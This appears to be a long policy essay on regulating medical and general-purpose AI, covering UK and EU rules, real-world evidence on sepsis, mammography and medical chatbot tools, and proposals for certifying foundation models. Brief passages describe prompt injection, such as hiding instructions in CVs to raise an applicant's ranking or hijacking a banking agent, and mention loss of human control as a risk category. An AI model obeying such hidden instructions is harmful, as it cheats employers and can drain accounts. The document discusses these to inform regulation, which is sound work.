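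The proposed contracts would serve the same purpose as transferred risk controls under DCB0129, but for a wider range of products. HTN reports that the Commission is concerned frontline staff may end up "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. A vendor can make almost any product look safe on paper by transferring enough checks to doctors. If both parties have to agree on the checks in a contract, the hospital at least gets a chance to object that its doctors have no time for them. A large hospital trust may negotiate hard, but a small practice will probably sign whatever the vendor sends.

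The Commission also found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as class I, the lowest-risk class, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. It suggests that some of these products need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals deploy them.

None of this is law yet. The MHRA's publication page, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), says that a cross-government response will follow. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely.

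### Should the AI Act apply to medical devices directly?

The EU is debating which law should contain the requirements for AI devices. Under current law, S must comply with the Medical Device Regulation now and also with the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2028. As part of a wider reform of device law, the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 to make that law the main framework for AI devices and leave the AI Act only a limited role, much as this summer's amendments did for machinery. The Commission's evaluation of the existing device rules had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, as Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices*, written for the European Parliament's research service.

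The device industry had hoped to get this sooner, through those same amendments. The Parliament supported the change, but the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the Council's view prevailed for medical devices in the agreement of 7 May. Machinery did get an exemption, which the trade association says came "following sustained pressure from Germany".

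MedTech Europe argues that device law already imposes rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says a second layer of rules adds complexity and paperwork without making devices safer, and could delay patients' access to new technology. The argument has some merit, because S already has a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation and a notified body, and gains little by describing the same risk twice in different words.

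However, the two laws overlap only in part. MDCG's guidance lists data governance, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight among what manufacturers must add to their existing systems for the AI Act. The guidance recommends combining the paperwork, but this doesn't remove the requirements. The amended AI Act lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where device law already has equivalent ones, as Taylor Wessing explains. Until the Commission uses that power, manufacturers must comply with both laws in full.

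The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, opposes the exemption. It warns that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so both groups have a financial interest in the outcome.

Some governments seem to have moved towards the industry's position since May. The Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several delegations supported a single framework for AI devices. Some of them wanted to add to the European Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for devices.

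On 3 December, the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the European Commission's proposal but made some changes. The TÜV-Verband criticised the result the same day, again objecting to exceptions from the AI Act. On 8 December, the member states agreed on their own position in the Council. The TÜV-Verband responded in *Medizinprodukte*, welcoming some progress but again seeing gaps, including weaker safety requirements for AI. It proposed lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record instead of lower requirements for all.

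The full Parliament aimed to vote early in 2027 and must then agree on a text with the Council. S therefore has to prepare for the AI Act's requirements without knowing whether they will apply to it directly.

The debate has mostly been about manufacturers, but if devices are treated like machinery, the change could again matter more to deployers. H would lose its Article 26 duties for S's software, which have no obvious place in device law. A reform could merge the two sets of product requirements and still keep Article 26 for hospitals. That would remove most of the duplication that MedTech Europe complains about, since manufacturers generally have no deployer's duties.

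## Evidence on whether tested performance holds at a new site

When H buys S's stroke software, it gets error rates that S measured on other hospitals' scans. Those rates may not hold at H, because H's patients and records may differ from those in S's tests. H may also use the software differently, for instance by sending alerts to a junior doctor, and H's staff may respond differently to the software's output.

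Hospitals are a good source of evidence because, unlike an employer such as R, they usually find out whether the software was right.

### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

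Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which funded the work, summarises the results in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%), though it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

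A common measure of such models is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of roughly 0.8, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Some of that gap comes from how the model was built and tested rather than from Michigan's patients. Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, while the Michigan team used official diagnostic criteria. The model's first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, a high score may only reflect the doctor's suspicion, which makes the model look accurate without helping anyone.

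Later tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### The second version did better, but unevenly

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

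| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figure was fairly accurate. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

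A hospital can't choose an alert threshold from the AUC, though. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. These differences remained even though all four health systems had already retrained the model on their own past patients. The study doesn't measure how the model would perform at a hospital that hadn't retrained it.

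Wong and colleagues think the type of patient explains much of the variation. The model did worse at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

The same thing can happen inside one organisation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in and around Boston. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole encounters, the same model on the same patients had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis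 was used. A hospital that compares its own result with the vendor's must therefore check that both used the same definition.

Dutta and colleagues used a *silent test*, in which the model produced scores that clinicians could not see. Wong and colleagues studied live alerts, which can bias the results because their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. A doctor who orders both because of an alert makes that alert more likely to count as correct. Reassuringly, Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. A silent test avoids this bias, but it does not show what staff will do with the alerts.

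### The same accuracy can produce very different false alarms

Even if the same software has identical error rates at two hospitals, their staff can have quite different experiences of it. Suppose S's software flags 90% of scans that show a blocked artery (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the other scans unflagged (its *specificity*). A stroke centre and a small-town hospital each run it on 1,000 scans. One in five patients at the stroke centre has a blocked artery, compared with one in fifty at the small-town hospital.

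| | Stroke centre | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a blocked artery | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without one | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 80 of 260, or 31% | 98 of 116, or 84% |

The general formula is:

False share = (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate) + sensitivity × disease rate]

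S's instructions for use would be accurate at both hospitals. But at the small one, about five alarms in six would be false, and a doctor there might reasonably stop hurrying to respond. S can't calculate the share of false alarms for each customer because it doesn't know their disease rates, but the small hospital can calculate its own before buying if S has stated the sensitivity and specificity.

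The calculation is only a first estimate, because specificity also varies between sites. If MetroHealth had applied Michigan's error rates for the sepsis model to its own disease rate of 1.8%, it would have expected about 6% of flagged patients to have sepsis. The real figure was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms among MetroHealth's patients than among Michigan's.

Counting patients also gives a different picture from counting alerts, because Epic's model recalculates each score every 15 minutes and one patient can set off many alerts in a day. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

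A hospital's own figures can also go out of date. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the first model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives the change in patients as one possible reason. Another is that even correct alerts become a nuisance when staff have no time to act on them.

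### Breast screening: the workflow was part of the test

The best evidence that AI can work well in ordinary use comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

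Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept any ratio below 1.20. The whole interval is below that limit, so the trial shows that AI was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show whether AI was better.

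These results belong to the whole procedure, including the rule about who reads what. Other trials used AI differently, as the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes:

- In the Swedish trial above, AI decided how many radiologists read each image. Screening found 29% more cancers, and the reading workload fell by 44%.
- In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists. Detection was about the same, at 1.04 times the usual rate.
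- In AI-STREAM, in South Korea, AI assisted a single radiologist. Detection rose by 14%.

The review calculates an average for the three trials but advises readers not to use it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. A clinic where one radiologist already reads each mammogram can't expect to save 44% of the work, since most of that saving came from dropping the second reader.

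A clinic that copied the Swedish procedure exactly might still use different software. The trial used version 1.7 of a CE-marked product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but the two performed almost equally on interval cancers. The newer version is probably an improvement, but the trial did not test it.

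Workflow affected the sepsis model too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the model could not give a usable warning for them. At Emory the figure was 10%. The model's value therefore depends partly on how fast a hospital draws and tests blood, which Epic does not control.

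### Accurate advice that people did not use

A language model's output depends on what the user types, and the user then decides what to do with the answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

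Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Some participants left out important symptoms. Others received several possible conditions from the model and did not pick the right one. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

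All three models are more than two years old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the size of the gap may have changed. But a provider can't find out by testing the model alone or by having another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and the results did not predict how real people would fare.

Medical training may help people use a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. The students presumably knew better than the public which details to enter and how to judge the reply, but they worked on written cases rather than with real patients.

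*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool built on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Kenya's device regulator had decided the product was outside its remit, so the trial was a more demanding check than the law required.

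Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients treated with the tool and 2.0% of those treated without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have a small benefit but is unlikely to have a large one. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans.

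A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, but the officers followed it fully in only 195. The panel considered the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. If the developer had published only the panel's rating of the advice, a clinic would have expected much more from the tool than it got.

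The contrast with breast screening may come partly from how much each system depended on users following its advice. The Swedish software itself decided which images a second radiologist would read, whereas the Kenyan officers could ignore every signal. Requiring officers to follow the advice would be a poor remedy, since the panel rated 42 of the 1,000 alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

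### How many hospitals check for themselves

This evidence suggests that a hospital should test an AI system on its own patients and then watch how staff use it. In the US, federal device law leaves both mostly to the hospital.

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. The trade news site MedTech Dive reports that 79% of these hospitals got models from their health-record software supplier, and that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them.

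Those figures come from a 2023 survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the following year.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that checked all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| After the model went live | not asked | 58% |

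The 2024 figures rise to 82%, 74% and 79% if we also count hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models. These higher figures are less useful to a patient, because she can't know whether anyone checked the model used to score her.

The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, but 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several bodies were accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. That could mean that review is thorough, or that each body assumes another has done the test. The survey also didn't cover how good the checks were, so a hospital that looked at fifty records could give the same answer as Mass General Brigham.

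Hospitals differ in how widely they check their predictive models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the checks that widely. Chang and colleagues report that larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to check accuracy and bias.

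There seems to be no newer national figure on checking. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses the 2025 survey but covers only adoption. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, most often to write notes from recorded appointments. The share with generative AI built into their health-record software rose from 32% to 61% in a year. Note-writing tools are harder to check than a sepsis score because someone has to compare the notes with what the doctor and patient said.

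Small hospitals face a statistical problem as well as a shortage of staff. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If a model caught 60% of 50 cases, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one. If only five of those patients belonged to a particular group, they would be too few to check for bias against that group. Small hospitals could pool their records or ask the vendor to run the test on their data. Asking the vendor is easier, but the company that sells the model would again be the one evaluating it.

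## General-purpose models and the case for certifying them

The clinical tool in the Kenyan trial ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not develop specifically for clinics. Many other products run on the same few models, and the argument for certifying these models is that someone could examine each one thoroughly, once, and every customer could rely on the result. The EU has not adopted this approach. M's model gets no CE marking, but M has other duties, which are quite demanding if its model is among the most advanced.

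### What M must write down

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended this summer, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. M must keep technical documentation and give it to authorities on request. It must give a second set of documents to firms like V that want to build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

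Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documents. *Annex XI*, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, covers the documents for authorities. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers those for firms like V.

| | For authorities | For V |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model should perform, and systems it can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, licence, architecture and size | Yes | Yes |
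| Training data | Type, origin and amount, how M selected it, and how M looked for biases | Type, origin and how M curated it |
| Design choices, computing power and energy use | Yes | Not listed |
| Test results | Yes, in more detail for the most advanced models | Not listed |

V would probably find the test results most useful, and it can argue that M should share them even though the annex doesn't list them. The annex sets only a minimum, and Article 53 requires documents that give V a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable V to meet its own obligations. M can answer that some results are trade secrets, which the same article protects.

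If they cannot agree, V can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission keeps complaints confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones, and V may hesitate to complain about the company that supplies its most important component.

If M publishes its model, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), under a free and open-source licence, M doesn't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses *systemic risk*. V would then get less paperwork but could examine the model itself.

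### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other security breaches.

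The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the rules for these models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

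M can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Its safety chapter names four risks that M must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take important decisions

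For cyberattacks, M first defines measurable tiers of capability. A model in a low tier might explain known attacks, while one in a high tier might break into a well-defended network with little human help. At least one tier must lie above what the model can do now. M then tests the model, trying as hard as a capable attacker would to get results from it. M estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and leaves a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

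Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or M has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

If M finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict access to it, add safeguards, and assess the model again. If M finds the risk acceptable, it reports its reasons to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which they would no longer hold. The Code does not require M to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model.

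### No stated use to judge the risk against

M's procedure resembles V's internal control in that both firms assess their own product, choose their own thresholds and answer to an authority afterwards. But they judge acceptable risk on different grounds.

V's technical documentation begins with the tool's intended purpose, as the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires. M's begins with the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into. One such task is comparing two texts, which V can use to build a tool for ranking applicants, while another customer uses it to find duplicate recipes.

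Suppose M's model leaves out an important fact in 2% of the documents it summarises. That error rate is harmless in summaries of restaurant reviews but alarming in summaries of patients' drug allergies. M has not chosen a use for the model, so it cannot say whether 2% is acceptable.

The Code largely avoids this difficulty by focusing on the worst things anyone could do with the model. M doesn't need to know its customers to decide that a model which helps people build a nerve agent is too dangerous to release without safeguards. This approach works for a few extreme harms, but V can't use it to determine whether the model is good enough to compare CVs.

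### The case for certifying the model

Suppose the EU required an independent body to certify M's model before release and let V rely on the certificate. The argument for this has three premises: only the developer can properly inspect the model, its defects pass to every product built on it, and one assessment costs less than thousands of separate ones.

Engler and Renda (2022) explain in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that a customer using a model through an application programming interface cannot look inside it and pays by the amount of data it sends, which discourages thorough testing. They considered it very difficult, and sometimes practically impossible, for such a customer to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. They wrote the paper for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, two months before ChatGPT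 came out.

The premise is mostly true, though somewhat overstated. V can attack its own tool through the interface, for instance by hiding instructions in a few hundred CVs and counting how many move up the ranking. But if the attacks succeed, V cannot look inside the model for the cause, and it may not know what M has already tried. The premise supports giving V better information as much as it supports a certificate.

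The European Commission justifies M's documentation duties by the premise about defects. *Recital 101* notes that one model may form the basis of many downstream systems. An applicant with a career break might apply to ten retail chains that use ten vendors' tools, all built on M's model, and lose points at every chain for the same reason. If each vendor had trained its own model, the errors would differ, and she might get an interview somewhere.

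Certification would also spread an assessor's mistakes, however, because hundreds of vendors might stop looking for a flaw that the assessor missed. Not every flaw does harm in every product. For example, bias against people who have taken career breaks makes no difference when the model is used to find duplicate recipes.

The cost premise depends on how much testing is the same for every vendor. Suppose 1,000 vendors each spend €50,000 on testing products built on M's model, or €50 million in total. If €10,000 of each budget pays for tests that would give every vendor the same result, a certificate could save at most €10 million, minus its own cost. The other €40 million pays for tests of each vendor's own product, such as V's comparison with experienced recruiters.

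Engler and Renda apply an idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that responsibility should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. They note that one firm may be better at detecting a risk and another at reducing it. The developer may know exactly how its model works but not what happens after the sale, while the customer sees the effects but doesn't know the cause.

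In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), most experts agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risks. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% depending on the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured results, and it was about systemic risks, so it offers little support for certifying a model's fairness in hiring.

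### The case against

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known argument against judging models in isolation. Their *AI safety is not a model property* points out that a phishing email is just an email. It might mention an approaching deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

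They make four recommendations:

- Put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.
- Ask how much risk a new model adds to what people can already do with other tools.
- Attack models to get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, not to prove that a model is safe.
- Have third parties lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot fix.

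They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. That seems right, and AI agents have made the point more important. A model that only writes an email has almost no information about the plan the email is part of, but an agent that scans a company's network, takes over an account and copies its files has much more. That information still may not show whether the company commissioned the work as a security test.

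General-purpose models are also hard to certify because they have no single purpose, but the EU came close to trying. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU, proposed that providers of general-purpose AI meet most of the high-risk requirements if anyone might use their product in a high-risk system. Providers would have had to declare conformity and register in the EU database. They could have avoided these requirements by excluding high-risk uses, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. They would also have had to act on statistically significant trends of misuse.

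This would have closed a gap in the present law, under which M can exclude hiring and keep collecting subscriptions from recruiters. But Engler and Renda objected that even a responsible, well-funded provider could not foresee and document every use. They added that a vendor should not assume that a certified model makes its own product compliant, or even helps. Instead of certification, they proposed that developers:

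- indicate which uses they had in mind and which they consider unsafe
- follow a voluntary code
- either work closely with customers that build high-risk systems, including after the sale, or sell them the model itself with extensive documentation

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer took a similar view in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argued that the law should focus on specific high-risk applications rather than the model, but should also set minimum standards for all large generative models and require firms to cooperate. They made an exception for discrimination, where they thought some rules could apply directly to the developer. They also wanted to extend the EU's rules on illegal online content to these models, so that users could report harmful output and the developer would have to respond.

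The final objection is that models change. M may release a new version every few months, and V may fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. A certificate for one version would be weak evidence about the next, although M could repeat the shared tests on each version without much work. V's changes are harder to address, because M may never see them.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the Act assumes too simple a chain from model to system to deployer. Many products now combine several models, and developers build models on the output of other models. If a tool used M's model and two others, R would learn little about the tool from a certificate for M's model. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published the paper with support from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

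They propose general principles of cooperation in place of fixed roles, more sharing of information about incidents, and guidance on general-purpose systems such as chatbots. They also want the EU to reconsider its computing thresholds, since a small model that learns from a larger one may be more capable than one would expect from its own training. But they don't oppose all assessment before a sale, because they accept that giving one firm primary responsibility at that stage can avoid duplicated work.

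### Testing the arguments on a biased ranking

M could test its model for bias without knowing anything about V. It could take 5,000 CVs, add a three-year career break to a copy of each, and have the model score both versions. Suppose the copies score 3 points lower on average and applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how R uses the scores. The table shows the chance of passing for equally qualified applicants.

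| R's rule | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Interview only the highest scorers | 10% | 5.7% |
| Reject only the lowest scorers | 90% | 84% |

A career break cuts an applicant's chances almost in half under the stricter rule and by about a fifteenth under the looser one. An assessor who had to certify the model as fair or unfair would be wrong about one of these employers. V's instructions to the model might also widen or narrow the gap before R saw any scores.

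This supports the case against certifying the model, but not against testing it. V would learn from M's 3 points to look for this problem, and could compare several developers' models before choosing one. M can also run the test once for all its customers.

Current law does not clearly require M to do so. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk and tells M to consider risks to non-discrimination, but bias is not among the four risks that M must always assess. M could also argue that bias in ranking CVs isn't specific to the most advanced models, since much weaker ones can rank CVs too. It would be better to require developers to run a standard set of bias tests and give the results to their customers. This is similar to the exception that Hacker and his colleagues proposed.

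### Testing them on a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal group wants to use M's model to shut down a hospital's computers. V's conformity assessment won't help, because it covers using the model to rank CVs. If one vendor's product blocks the attack, the group can try another built on the same model, or go to M directly. The hospital may not be a customer of any of these firms, so it can't protect itself by choosing a safer product.

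M is in a much better position to act. It can measure how much of an attack the model completes on a copy of a real network. It can train the model to refuse, give the strongest version only to customers it has vetted, and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour such monitoring, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about the user's intentions than a single request.

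M can also judge this risk without knowing about V's shops, because the damage from a hospital shutdown is much the same whichever product the attackers used. The premises of the case for certification therefore hold much better for this risk than for biased ranking.

Context still matters to some extent, because a security company testing the hospital's network for weaknesses sends the model many of the same requests as the criminals. If M's model refuses them all, defenders lose a useful tool, and the criminals may switch to another model. Vetting customers works better than refusing everyone, but it means M decides who may use a capability, which is more like authorizing a deployment than certifying a product.

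In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software weaknesses. Their finding concerns the models of that time and is weak evidence about today's. Their advice to strengthen defences outside the model is still sound, because a hospital that repairs its software promptly is harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses.

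If M publishes the model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and M cannot recall the copies. Assessment before release then matters more, because it may be the last chance to prevent harm.

### Dividing the duties by kind of risk

These examples suggest that the law should assign duties partly by kind of risk. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases the division on who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who is capable of acting. On his view, developers should have duties of transparency and safety, while firms that adapt or use a model should manage the risks of their particular setting. A division along these lines might look like this:

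| Risk | Who judges whether it is acceptable | What M contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a serious cyberattack | M, with an outside check before release | Tests, safeguards and control of access |
| Hidden instructions in a document | V, for its own product | Figures on how often such tricks work |
| Biased ranking of applicants | V for the tool, R for its own use of the scores | Results of standard bias tests |

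The EU already follows this division to some extent. Article 55 covers the most extreme risks of models, and the high-risk rules cover systems. The EU's rules are weakest on the lower two rows, where M's test results would help V most but Annex XII does not list them.

Responsibility can't be divided perfectly cleanly, because the harm a model's weakness can cause depends on how the model is used. M's model is vulnerable to hidden instructions. In V's tool, this weakness might get one applicant an undeserved interview, but in an agent with access to a company's bank account, it could let an attacker empty the account. M should measure the weakness and try to reduce it, but only the firm that connects the model to the bank account can judge how much of it is tolerable.

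The word "certified" would also be misleading. If an assessor approved M's model because it gave little help to hackers, V might advertise a tool "built on a certified model", and R might take this as evidence that the ranking was fair. A narrower label, such as "assessed for cyberattack risk", would be more accurate, though less impressive.

Under the Code, M sets the criteria for judging extreme risks and makes the final decision on whether its model meets them, after hearing from outside evaluators. This is the weakest point of the EU's arrangement, because M loses money every week it holds a model back, and most of the people a cyberattack could hurt are not its customers.

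### The United States: government control of the model itself

The US government has begun to intervene directly in releases. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that this access would come up to 30 days before release. That is about as long as the EU's Code suggests for a single evaluation.

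The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it.

On 12 June, however, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to do this. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to block everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

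According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term norm, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

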